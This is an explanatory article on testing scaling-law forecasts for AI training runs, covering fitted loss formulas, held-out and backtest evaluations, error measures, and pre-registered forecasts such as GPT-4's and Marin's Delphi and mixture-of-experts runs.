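# Hindcasting and Out-of-Sample Tests of AI Scaling Extrapolations

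## Scaling laws, held-out tests and how error is measured

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a machine learning model's performance to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. To plan a large training run, AI developers train a series of much smaller models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the larger run. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi point out in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that such forecasts guide decisions that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An out-of-sample test compares a forecast with the result of a run that was not used in the fit. Climate scientists have a related practice called hindcasting, in which they run a model over past decades and compare its output with the historical record.

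Small training runs are attractive because they use little compute. If a developer increases a model's size and its training data at the same rate, the compute needed for training grows with the square of the model's size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate that training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training about a thousand models with 34 million.

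### The formula

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured on text outside the training set. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4. A loss of 3 means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens was about 5 percent.

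Three quantities measure scale. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of training tokens. C is the training compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). For ordinary models C ≈ 6ND, because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the network and four in the backward pass. Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) notes that the approximation fails for models that process very long passages at once, because the number of operations per token then also rises with the length of the passage.

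The most widely used scaling law comes from the same DeepMind project. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling a replication attempt* gives it as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Text is partly unpredictable, and no model can do anything about that. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters and the third is the penalty for having seen only D tokens. A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. Researchers estimate all five constants from the runs they have. (What the DeepMind team estimated, and what others found on refitting the same data, is a story of its own.)

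A forecaster often wants loss as a function of compute alone. Suppose the developer splits each compute budget between N and D in the best way. At the best split αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, since otherwise a shift from one resource to the other would lower the loss. Together with C = 6ND this gives

L(C) = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

The second term is the reducible loss. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, note that with an exponent of γ, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−γ, and halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/γ) times the compute. If γ = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.89, and halving it takes about a million times the compute.

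Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, stress that the constants in a fit of this kind hold for only one architecture, one distribution of training data and one training recipe, so a developer who changes the recipe partway through a series of models is no longer extending the same curve. They also point out that the formula does not distinguish fresh tokens from repeated ones and cannot represent overfitting, where a bigger model does worse because it has memorised too small a dataset. They add that the predicted loss goes to infinity as the data shrink to nothing, when it should level off at the loss of blind guessing.

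### Why a close fit is weak evidence

Take an invented case. A developer's largest run used C₀ FLOP and reached a loss of 3.0, and the fitted law has an irreducible loss of 1.7, which leaves 1.3 reducible. The exponent in compute is 0.05:

L(C) = 1.7 + 1.3 × (C/C₀)^−0.05

The planned run is 300 times larger, so the extrapolation factor is 300. Since 300^−0.05 is about 0.752, the reducible loss should fall to 0.98 and the total loss to about 2.68.

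Suppose a second curve has an irreducible loss of 2.2 and an exponent of 0.076. Over the hundredfold range of compute below C₀, it differs from the first curve by at most about 0.005, which is too little for an ordinary set of training runs to distinguish them. At 300 times C₀, the second curve gives a loss of 2.72 and the gap is 0.04, about eight times the largest gap within the data. On the first curve, a 0.04 change in loss corresponds to a more than twofold change in compute.

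The main difficulty in extrapolating a scaling law is estimating the irreducible loss, the floor that loss approaches as scale increases. Runs far above this floor give the total loss but very little information about how much of it is irreducible, and an error in the floor then distorts the fitted exponent, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns. Lourie and colleagues showed the difficulty with real models. They drew independent samples of 128 training runs at four sizes, from 4 to 34 million parameters, and fitted a law to each sample. The laws agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss, which almost entirely determine forecasts at large enough scales, varied wildly.

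The spread can be much larger than in the invented case, where only one assumption changed. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for all the curves that fit a set of runs about equally well. On synthetic data, they found two curves with fitting errors within 1 percent of the minimum that differ 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss at 300 times the fitted range. For four published series of real runs, the corresponding difference ranged from 14-fold to 146-fold among curves that fit at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. Some of the spread on real runs arises because the standard procedure's fitting error was 2 to 180 percent above the minimum, but the synthetic result shows that better optimisation would not remove the ambiguity.

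Such ambiguity can reverse a design decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalisation layers in a transformer, the standard architecture of language models. They analysed the same runs in two ways. When each design had its own irreducible loss, the design that did worse at every size they tried appeared to overtake the other eventually, but when the two shared one irreducible loss, it never caught up.

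All of this assumes that the true curve remains a power law plus a constant beyond the largest run. If the curve bends there, predictions past the bend can be wrong even when the fit to the earlier runs is perfect. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can be extrapolated accurately.

### What the forecaster could have known

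If a close fit is poor evidence that a scaling law extrapolates well, the law has to be tested on runs that were not used to fit it. The strength of that test depends on what the forecaster could have known when choosing the curve.

An in-sample test measures a curve's accuracy on the same points it was fitted to. In a held-out test, the analyst leaves some runs out of the fit and uses them only to check the prediction. The error can be larger on held-out runs even when the extrapolation is modest. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, a 2026 paper, fitted a scaling law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, with a typical error of 0.048 in the logarithm of the loss, or roughly 5 percent. On held-out models 2 to 20 times larger, the error was 0.079.

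If the analyst holds out a random tenth of the runs, most of them lie between runs that stayed in, so the test is one of interpolation. Bryant and Liu instead held out roughly the most expensive tenth, which is closer to what forecasters have to do. Averages can also mislead. *Skaling* (2026) tested several formulas on 112 expensive held-out runs. The standard formula did worst on runs with a near-optimal balance of parameters and data, which are the runs developers mostly care about. It missed by 3.47 percent on those runs, while its pooled error was about a third lower.

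A held-out run usually exists before the analysis starts, so the prediction is a hindcast, a prediction of something that has already happened. An analyst who has seen the result can try one functional form after another until one fits the held-out points, even without intending to cheat. One defence is to hold out a second set of runs. Lourie and colleagues fitted on models of up to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million for validation, and kept the 268-million size for the final test.

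A backtest is a stricter kind of hindcast. The analyst picks a cutoff date, reruns the whole forecasting method using only data available before it, and scores the result against what came after. Backtests suit models that other companies have already released, since the analyst can't commission new training runs for them. A backtest controls the data that go into the method, but the analyst who devised the method lived through the forecast period, so hindsight may have shaped it.

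Only a registered forecast, in which the forecaster publishes the prediction and the method before the outcome exists, closes that gap. Marin's *About Delphi* describes one that came within 0.2 percent of the final loss. Some tests fall just short of this standard. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, the researchers fitted their law before training five further models at up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. The largest error was 0.66 percent. This order rules out tuning the curve to those five losses, but without a dated public record, readers have to trust that the researchers followed it. Even a registered forecast of a single large run provides only one observation.

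### How large is a miss?

The most common measure is relative error, the gap between predicted and measured loss divided by the measured loss. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) estimated more than a thousand scaling laws from 485 published models and concluded that the best error is typically 4 percent. They also noted that restarting training from a different random seed can change the loss by up to 3.5 percent. Teams that control every run in the series get far lower errors, as the particle-physics result shows.

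Whether a 4 percent error is good depends on how large the error of a crude baseline would be. Choshen and colleagues tested a baseline that assumes the large model will do no better than the best small model in the fit, and its average error was 18 percent. A skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the baseline's. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that only matches the baseline scores 0. An error of 4 percent against a baseline error of 18 percent scores about 0.78.

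Researchers report error on benchmark scores in absolute percentage points. Relative error makes little sense here because accuracy runs from 0 to 100 percent, and blind guessing scores about 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options. If a forecaster predicts 4 percent and the model scores 2, the relative error is 100 percent, but the absolute error of two points is more informative. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, reports an average absolute error of 2.04 points over 66 tasks for its own method and 3.29 for a conventional S-shaped curve.

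The last measure converts a miss in loss into compute. Researchers already compare training methods this way: the compute-equivalent gain, in the definition that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses, is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to match a given performance. The same conversion works for forecasts. One turns the scaling law around and asks what compute would have produced the loss that the run actually reached:

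C*(L) = (K/(L − E))^(1/γ)

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, used this formula to express the damage from repeated training documents as wasted compute. Increases in loss of 2 to 4 percent were equivalent to wasting 19 to 33 percent of the compute. Any error in the fitted floor carries over into the compute estimate, and they warn that six runs are barely enough to fit three constants.

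Suppose the forecast of 2.68 for the invented run is off by 0.2 percent, or about 0.005. That is 0.55 percent of the reducible loss of 0.98. With an exponent of 0.05, a 0.55 percent change in reducible loss corresponds to about a 12 percent change in compute (1/0.05 = 20, and 1.0055^20 ≈ 1.12). The forecast is still good, but its error looks much larger when stated as compute than as a percentage of total loss.

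The percentage flatters because of its denominator. Most of the 2.68 was never in doubt: 1.7 of it is irreducible under the fitted law, and the developer already had a model at 3.0. The only thing at issue was how far below 3.0 the new run would land, and the predicted improvement was about 0.32. A forecaster who predicted no improvement whatever would have missed by just 12 percent. Here is how various misses look when the run comes in worse than forecast:

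| Miss as share of loss | Miss in loss | Share of predicted improvement | Compute needed to make up the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.005 | 1.7% | 1.12 times |
| 1% | 0.027 | 8% | 1.7 times |
| 2% | 0.054 | 17% | 2.9 times |
| 4% | 0.107 | 33% | 8 times |
| 12% (no improvement achieved) | 0.32 | 100% | 300 times |

The third column is the fairer measure because it divides the error by the improvement the forecaster predicted. On this law, an error of 4 percent would mean that a third of the predicted improvement failed to appear. (A skill score against the guess of no improvement divides the error by the actual improvement instead, and in that row it would be about 0.5.) The measure is useful only for long extrapolations. For a run only twice the size of C₀, the predicted improvement is 0.044, which is less than the difference a change of random seed can make, so even an excellent law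 could look worthless.

### Loss, benchmark scores and behaviour

The forecasts discussed so far are of loss, which is the easiest quantity to forecast. Loss is an average over many predictions, usually changes smoothly with scale, and means the same thing for small models as for large ones. A larger run held out from the fit tests the forecast directly.

Forecasters commonly predict benchmark scores in two steps, first the loss from scale and then the score from the loss, and either step can fail. A test that starts from the large model's measured loss checks only the second step. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities as long as the pretraining data stay the same, so a new data mixture can make a forecast of scores wrong even if the forecast of loss is accurate. They also cite earlier work in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled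 reliably. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that absolute error grew with the distance of the extrapolation and that individual tasks varied a great deal. A test therefore has to score tasks separately as well as together, because an average over many tasks can look predictable even when the one task that matters to a developer does not.

Behaviour is the hardest of the three to forecast. An ability may be absent from every model in the fit and appear in the next one, or a tendency may improve with size for a while and then get worse. In the first case, the small models provide no data to fit a curve to, and a low error on loss doesn't indicate whether the ability will appear. Li and colleagues call the prediction of new abilities an open question. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* argues more broadly that even when researchers extrapolate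 trends successfully, it is unclear how those trends translate into what AI systems do. A forecast of behaviour has to specify in advance both the behaviour and the threshold at which it counts as having appeared. A fair score must also count the behaviours that appeared but that nobody forecast.

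## Predicting larger training runs that were held out of the fit

The most direct test of a loss forecast is to train the larger model and compare its loss with the prediction. The small models used in the fit form a ladder, meaning they share one recipe and differ only in size and amount of training data.

### Building a ladder

The particle-physics study, *Predict before you train*, is a convenient example because its runs used little compute and it reports every prediction. Its models sort jets, the sprays of particles that fly out of collisions, into 210 classes. The researchers picked ten compute budgets between 3 × 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, training the smaller ones on more jets to keep compute constant. For each combination of budget and size, they tried several learning rates and up to three random seeds and kept the run with the lowest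 loss, which left 136 data points. Tuning matters because if the smallest models are badly tuned, loss appears to fall faster with compute than it should.

They then set the cutoff at 10¹⁹ FLOP, fitted the standard law's five constants to everything below it, and only afterwards trained five larger models. They made each prediction by putting the new model's parameter count and amount of training data into the formula.

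| Parameters | Compute relative to the largest budget in the fit | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 4.7 times | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 times | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 times | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37 times | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 times | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

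The mean error is 0.26 percent. A simple guess would have done much worse, even though the losses lie close together. The fitted law gives a loss of about 0.84 for the best run the ladder could have contained, and a forecast of no improvement on that would have missed the five runs by about 9 percent on average. Against this baseline, the law has a skill score of about 0.97.

The larger models were trained somewhat differently, however. Their batches were 32 times as large, and they went through the data about 2.8 times, whereas no model in the ladder completed a single pass. The study also measures loss on the training data. This is harmless for the ladder models, which never saw a jet twice, but it may make the larger models look better than they would on new jets. Although the forecast was accurate, it did not settle the irreducible loss, which anyone extending the law much further would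 still have to guess. The best fit was practically zero, but values up to about 0.2 fitted almost equally well.

### Where to draw the cutoff

A ladder that varies both model size and data forms a grid of runs, which the analyst can split into fitted and held-out sets in several ways. Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, tried four splits on the same 35 models. They fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, an older Google language model, to match search queries with documents, using seven data budgets from 5,000 to 320,000 examples.

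Holding out one size at a time and refitting on the other four gave a mean error of 3.28 percent. Holding out one data budget at a time gave 2.77 percent. The corner test used a fit to only the three smallest sizes, with at most 80,000 examples, to predict the two largest sizes at the two largest budgets, and the error rose to 4.45 percent. The same fit had a mean error of 3.14 percent over all 20 runs excluded from it.

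Leaving out one size at a time mostly tests interpolation, because three of the five sizes have a neighbour on each side. The corner is closest to what a developer faces, but it contains only four runs. The averages also hide some large errors. When a whole size was left out, the worst single error was 9.95 percent.

Much larger grids show the same pattern. In *Skaling*, researchers at Meta used 404 training configurations from an earlier project called Farseer, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and 134 of their own. They held out random runs from inside each grid, then the largest models, then the largest data budgets, and finally a few runs beyond the grid in both directions. They fitted the standard Chinchilla formula and a variant with one more constant:

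L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the standard formula, in which extra data lower the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. With any other k, the value of extra data depends on the model's size. The fitted k came out between 0.31 and 0.45 on these two grids. The mean errors were:

| Held-out runs | Farseer grid, standard | Farseer grid, with k | Meta's grid, standard | Meta's grid, with k |
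|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs inside the grid | 0.77% | 0.41% | 0.81% | 0.33% |
| Larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| More data | 1.98% | 0.88% | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| Both, beyond the grid | 2.46% | 2.31% | 5.17% | 0.70% |

Inside the grids, the standard formula explained more than 99 percent of the variation in loss, so an analyst who checked only that fit would not have expected the 5 percent error outside them. The extra constant improves every entry, but the improvement is trivial on the far corner of the Farseer grid, and the large improvement on Meta's own grid is based on three runs.

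The choice of ladder matters as well as the choice of formula. Most of the compute in a full grid goes to training the largest models on the most data. The Meta researchers therefore tried an L-shaped ladder, which varies the data only for the small models and the size only at small data budgets, and uses about a fifth of the compute. On their own grid, this raised the standard formula's error in the far corner from 5.17 to 14.63 percent, while the error of the formula with k rose only from 0.70 to 1.15 percent. Such a ladder can therefore work, but only if the formula correctly describes how size and data interact.

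### From five small runs to 300 times the compute

The idea of predicting loss from smaller runs predates today's large language models. Hestness and colleagues reported in 2017 that loss falls along power laws as the training set grows. In 2019, Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed a formula that predicts loss from model size and data together, an approach that Chinchilla later made standard.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, took the test much further. They trained 104 language models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public datasets. Their particular interest was over-training, in which a developer trains a small model on far more data than is optimal for the compute, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. They assumed that parameters and data have equal exponents, which allowed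 them to rewrite the standard law in terms of compute C and the number of training tokens per parameter, M:

L(C, M) = E + (aM^γ + bM^−γ) / C^γ

Under this formula, over-training raises the reducible loss by a constant factor without changing how fast it falls with compute. If that is right, a developer can learn from tiny models how much over-training raises the loss.

They fitted the four constants to just five runs, the largest of which had 411 million parameters. Four of the five runs had 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the optimum, and one very small model had 320. From these they predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 640 tokens per parameter, and of a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 20. Each took roughly 300 times the compute of the five small runs together, and each prediction was off by 0.7 percent. By the ratio to the largest single run in the fit,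 the extrapolation factors were about 370 and 280. For a sense of scale, on the invented law in the previous section a miss of 0.7 percent at 300 times the compute is about 6 percent of the predicted improvement. (They also predicted average benchmark error, which needed a more expensive ladder.)

The researchers already had good reason to think that their ladder led smoothly to 6.9 billion parameters before they did the final runs. Before building the ladder, they had trained 435 small models on another data mixture, kept those that did best for their compute, and removed a group that did better than the general trend, which they attributed to a quirk of batch size. They then chose four configurations that followed the trend and checked that it extended to the losses of 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter models they had already trained at 20 tokens per parameter. The final runs used different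 data, so their losses were still new. The over-trained prediction is more impressive than the 6.9-billion one because the researchers did no further tuning for other values of M.

Gadre and colleagues also looked for cases where the law fails. Runs with only 5 tokens per parameter deviated from the trend. For models trained on filtered English web text, the law often predicted loss on computer code badly, although loss on German, rather surprisingly, remained predictable.

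A scaling law fitted on one dataset can help predict loss on another. For *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 88 models on each of six datasets, including one of only code. For each dataset, they held out a model of 3.3 billion parameters, trained with 20 times the largest compute used in the fit. They paired models of the same size and token count across datasets and found that the reducible loss on one dataset is close to a power of the reducible loss on another. The relation also held for these larger models. With as few as eight runs on a new dataset, translating a law from an old dataset gave substantially better predictions than fitting one to the eight runs alone.

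### Ladders that other people built

The teams behind those tests designed their own ladders. Choshen and colleagues instead used models that others had trained, from more than 40 families. For every family, they held out the largest size, fitted the standard formula to the rest, and tested its predictions on several late checkpoints of the largest model, because loss fluctuates during training. The best error they could typically get was the 4 percent mentioned earlier.

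This is so much worse than 0.7 percent partly because some families contain very few models, so a single badly behaved one can throw off the fit. Having more small models can therefore help more than having one larger model, although a larger model is usually the better guide when all else is equal. The error also tends to grow with the gap in size between the largest model used in the fit and the model being predicted. In one experiment, the constants for model size came from an earlier study, and only the rest were estimated from the family at hand. For Meta's OPT family, predictions of the 175-billion-parameter model missed by 37 percent when the largest model used had 8.7 billion parameters, by 25 percent with 13 billion and by 15 percent with 30 billion. For another family, OLMo, checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model were enough to predict a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1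 percent.

The most useful practical finding from Choshen and colleagues is that including checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, substantially improves accuracy if the analyst drops roughly the first tenth of training. Researchers have often discarded checkpoints and fitted only final losses because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so a model halfway through a long run is not equivalent to one that finished a run half as long. A developer can also start training the large model itself and extrapolate its loss curve, but may have to pay for up to 30 percent of the full run before the estimate is reliable.

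### When the data run out

All these laws are easiest to test when every training token is new. Developers who run short of text repeat it or paraphrase it, and the formula then has to account for how much a repeated token helps compared with a new one.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* does this by counting each repeated or paraphrased token as a fraction of a fresh one. The fraction shrinks with more repetition, and shrinks faster for larger models. The held-out test described earlier, in which the error rose from 0.048 to 0.079, included runs with up to 64 passes over the same data. The paper concludes that the law "transfers cleanly", which is generous. An error of about 8 percent on models at most 20 times larger is poor compared with the results above, and much of it was present before any extrapolation. Two model sizes are also too few to determine the three constants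 in E + A/N^α, because infinitely many combinations give the same values at both sizes unless something else constrains them.

Bryant and Liu's formula adds a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the size of the model and shrinks with the number of distinct examples. It also caps the loss at the level of blind guessing. They tested it on nine sets of runs, four of their own and five that other groups had published. For each set, they ran one test holding out the runs that used the most compute and another holding out the runs with the most distinct data. Of the six formulas they compared, theirs had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests. On the original Chinchilla runs, for example, its error on the highest-compute runs was 0.008 in log loss, compared with 0.023 for the standard formula.

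The newer formula lost on the high-compute runs of a set of models trained on children's stories, where its error of 0.183 was more than twice that of an older formula for repeated data. It also lost on the largest data budget in a set of digit classifiers. The tally slightly overstates the number of separate tests. On the runs of Gadre and colleagues, the two kinds of hold-out give identical figures for every formula, presumably because both removed the same runs.

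### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning: the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The quantity to forecast is now a success rate, which can't rise above 100 percent, so a power law that goes on improving forever is the wrong shape. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), fitted an S-shaped curve and extended it to longer runs:

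R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^γ)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and γ sets how abruptly the gain comes. The held-out part can be the later stretch of the same run, so this test takes less compute than training a series of different models.

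The ceiling causes the same trouble as the irreducible loss in pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, could not identify it reliably from runs that had not begun to level off. They pretrained chess models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Only the smallest of the four model sizes, with 20 million parameters, came near its ceiling within their compute budget, and they estimate that the larger ones would need about ten times as much compute to do so.

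They therefore modelled the middle of the curve instead of the ceiling. In the middle, the success rate rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The line's height depends on the model's pretraining loss, and its slope depends on the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, on model size. The resulting single law covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and it can predict the result of a recipe nobody has run.

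To test the law, Shen and colleagues removed one model size at a time and refitted everything, including the law for pretraining loss. The typical error in the predicted success rate was 1.3 percentage points for the 20-million-parameter models, 1.6 for 50 million, 1.7 for 200 million and 4.8 for 680 million. Only the last case tests the law on a model larger than any in the fit, and that model has just 3.4 times as many parameters as the largest one fitted. The researchers treat 4.8 points as the minimum error to expect beyond 680 million parameters, which seems right. They also predicted success rates for two sizes that were never used to fit the law, with an overall error of 2.3 points, but both fall between sizes that were used.

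Another of their tests held out one run at a time and also predicted its pretraining loss. The overall error was 1.9 points, but for the median run, the predicted curve fitted worse than a flat line at that run's own average. As they point out, many of the runs barely improved, so there was little variation to explain, and no forecaster would have known the average beforehand. Still, the law evidently predicts how good a model will be more accurately than how it improves.

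### What the researchers already knew

A successful held-out test is good evidence that one training recipe scales smoothly over the range tested. It is weaker evidence for the fitted formula, because in most of this work the researchers chose the formula after seeing the large runs.

Fu and Zhan compared three formulas on all 35 of their models, picked the one that fitted best, and ran hold-out tests only on that one. The four models in the corner therefore helped select the formula, even though they did not influence its constants. The Meta researchers likewise motivate the extra constant in *Skaling* by measuring how size and data interact across the entire Farseer grid, including the runs they later hold out. Their second grid is better evidence because the argument for the formula did not depend on it. The five published sets of runs in Bryant and Liu are better evidence for the same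 reason, although anyone can look at public results before choosing a formula. The particle-physics researchers avoided the problem by training the large models last.

Failed held-out tests may also go unreported. A team whose ladder misses the large run has good reason to look for a bug, retune the small models and try again, and its paper will naturally describe the version that worked. Most published failures are of someone else's formula, in papers that propose a new one. The collection that Choshen and colleagues assembled comes closest to correcting for selective reporting, because they did not design the ladders and ran the same procedure on all of them. The prediction errors in that collection are several times larger than those that teams report for their own ladders. Looser control over the recipes would explain much of that gap, and selective publication could explain some of it,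 but nobody has measured how much.

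## Forecasts published before the training run

Publishing a forecast before training makes it much harder to choose the formula after seeing the result or to hide a failure. The forecaster commits to a functional form, a set of small runs and a recipe for the large one before anyone knows the outcome. In the invented case above, two curves that fitted the small runs almost equally well predicted losses of 2.68 and 2.72. If the actual loss is 2.71, an analyst who picks the curve afterwards can report a miss of 0.4 percent, while one who registered the 2.68 curve has to report 1.1 percent. Readers who saw the forecast can also ask why if the result is never published.

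The forecaster has to commit to the curve, the text on which to measure the loss, and the rule for dropping odd small runs from the fit. Gadre and colleagues, for instance, removed a group of small models that did better than the trend. That was reasonable, but a forecaster should register such decisions in advance.

### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made forecasting a large run widely known. The company fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using the run's early results. On the published graph, GPT-4's final loss falls almost exactly on the curve.

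OpenAI also forecast an ability. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and a model passes a problem if its program passes the tests. The company fitted this formula to models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−mean of log(pass rate) = αC^−k

The left side of the formula behaves like a loss. If it falls from 2 to 1, the geometric average of the pass rates rises from about 14 to 37 percent. The formula has no irreducible term, so it implies that with enough compute a model would pass every problem every time.

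The logarithm causes a difficulty, because a small model that never solves a problem has a pass rate of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. By its account, the forecasts for the other groups did almost as well, except that GPT-4 fell short on the easiest. The method can't say anything about problems that no small model ever solves. (The company conceded that some abilities remain hard to predict, and gave a task called hindsight neglect as an example.)

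OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, architecture, training compute, data or training method. The graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the code used to measure the loss is private. The company wrote that it had registered the HumanEval predictions before training finished, but it did so internally and published the forecasts and results together. They were therefore held-out tests rather than registered forecasts under the definition used here. The extrapolation factor of 10,000 is far larger than any in the previous section, but outsiders cannot verify it.

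### Delphi

Marin is an open project that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024. Its engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit, and publish their code, data recipes and training logs. Their early large runs would have been poor subjects for a forecast. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team more or less guessed the settings for a 32-billion-parameter model and launched it on whatever chips were free. The loss began to spike, and the team had to alter the architecture partway through. According to Marin's retrospective, the spikes were much more frequent than in the earlier 8-billion-parameter run, and the team changed the batch size to suit the hardware it had that month.

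Delphi, released by the project in May 2026, replaced this improvisation with a fixed recipe. It is a suite of models with training budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. At each of the smaller budgets, the team trained models of several sizes, as in the particle-physics study. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* describes one with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on only about one token per parameter. This is an inefficient use of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but the team needed models that were too large as well as models that were too small to locate the best size in between. The team excluded its runs at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP from the fit.

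The largest of the three had 25 billion parameters and 628 billion training tokens. According to Marin, the registered forecast missed its final loss by 0.2 percent and used 300 times less compute than the run. The factor of 300 probably compares the run with the largest single runs in the fit, because two runs at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP would already exceed a 300th of the large run's 10²³ FLOP. Delphi also includes repeat runs with different random seeds at the held-out budgets, so readers can compare the miss with ordinary variation between runs.

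Nobody can afford to search for the best learning rate at 10²³ FLOP. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters.) Delphi's recipe calculates it instead. The team starts from settings that suit a reference run of 2.5 billion tokens and adapts them to larger models with a published method called Complete(d)P. It then multiplies the learning rate by a correction for the length of training:

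(2.5 billion / number of training tokens)^0.3

The correction is 0.74 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 0.19 for the 25-billion-parameter model. The recipe also removes the need to choose a weight decay, the setting that normally keeps weights from growing too large, because its optimiser, AdamH, holds each weight matrix at its initial overall magnitude.

Batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, also changed. The two models' token and step counts imply batches of 32 sequences for the smaller model and 2,048 for the larger, with 4,096 tokens in each sequence. The batch grew 64-fold while the training data grew 90-fold, so the larger run needed only about 40 percent more updates. The forecast therefore tested the tuning rules as well as the loss formula. If the forecast had failed, the loss alone would not have been enough to tell whether the rules or the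 formula was wrong.

Marin also used the suite to forecast scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and HumanEval. Below about 10²¹ FLOP, the models score near chance on these tests, so there is no trend in accuracy to extend. The team therefore started by extrapolating a quantity that improves smoothly. For MMLU this was the log-probability of the answer choices, and for the other two it was the bits per byte the model needs to encode the answer text. The team then converted that quantity into a score with an S-shaped curve fitted to models from outside the suite.

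The second step works because other developers have already trained models that do well on these tests. A developer whose next model will be better than any model in the pool has no data for the upper part of the curve. The 0.2 percent figure is an error in loss, so it does not apply to the benchmarks.

### Marin's mixture-of-experts runs

The project's later forecasts concern mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Their training compute depends on the active parameters, the ones each token passes through.

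*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the team launched a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and preregistered a forecast of 2.252 for its final loss. According to the summary accompanying Liang's post, the run beat the forecast. Hall puts the result within 1 percent of it, so the final loss must have been between about 2.23 and 2.25. The new design was expected to need 6.7 times less compute than Delphi's in theory, and 3.6 times less in practice on the team's chips. If the real curve resembles the invented one, where a 1 percent difference in loss corresponds to a 1.7-fold difference in compute, an error of up to 1 percent is small enough to test that claim.

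The largest run so far began in August 2026 and is training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) announced a public forecast based on runs 300 times smaller. The forecast is for the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from hundreds of sources. This is a better choice than the training loss, which depends on the training data. For example, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the 67-billion-parameter Snowball model had a lower training loss than the 129-billion-parameter model partly because Snowball's data contained more code, which is easier to predict.

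| Model | Approximate training compute | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, 25 billion parameters | 10²³ FLOP | Final loss | Missed by 0.2% |
| 129 billion, 16 billion active | 10²³ FLOP | Final loss of 2.252 | Better than forecast, by less than 1% |
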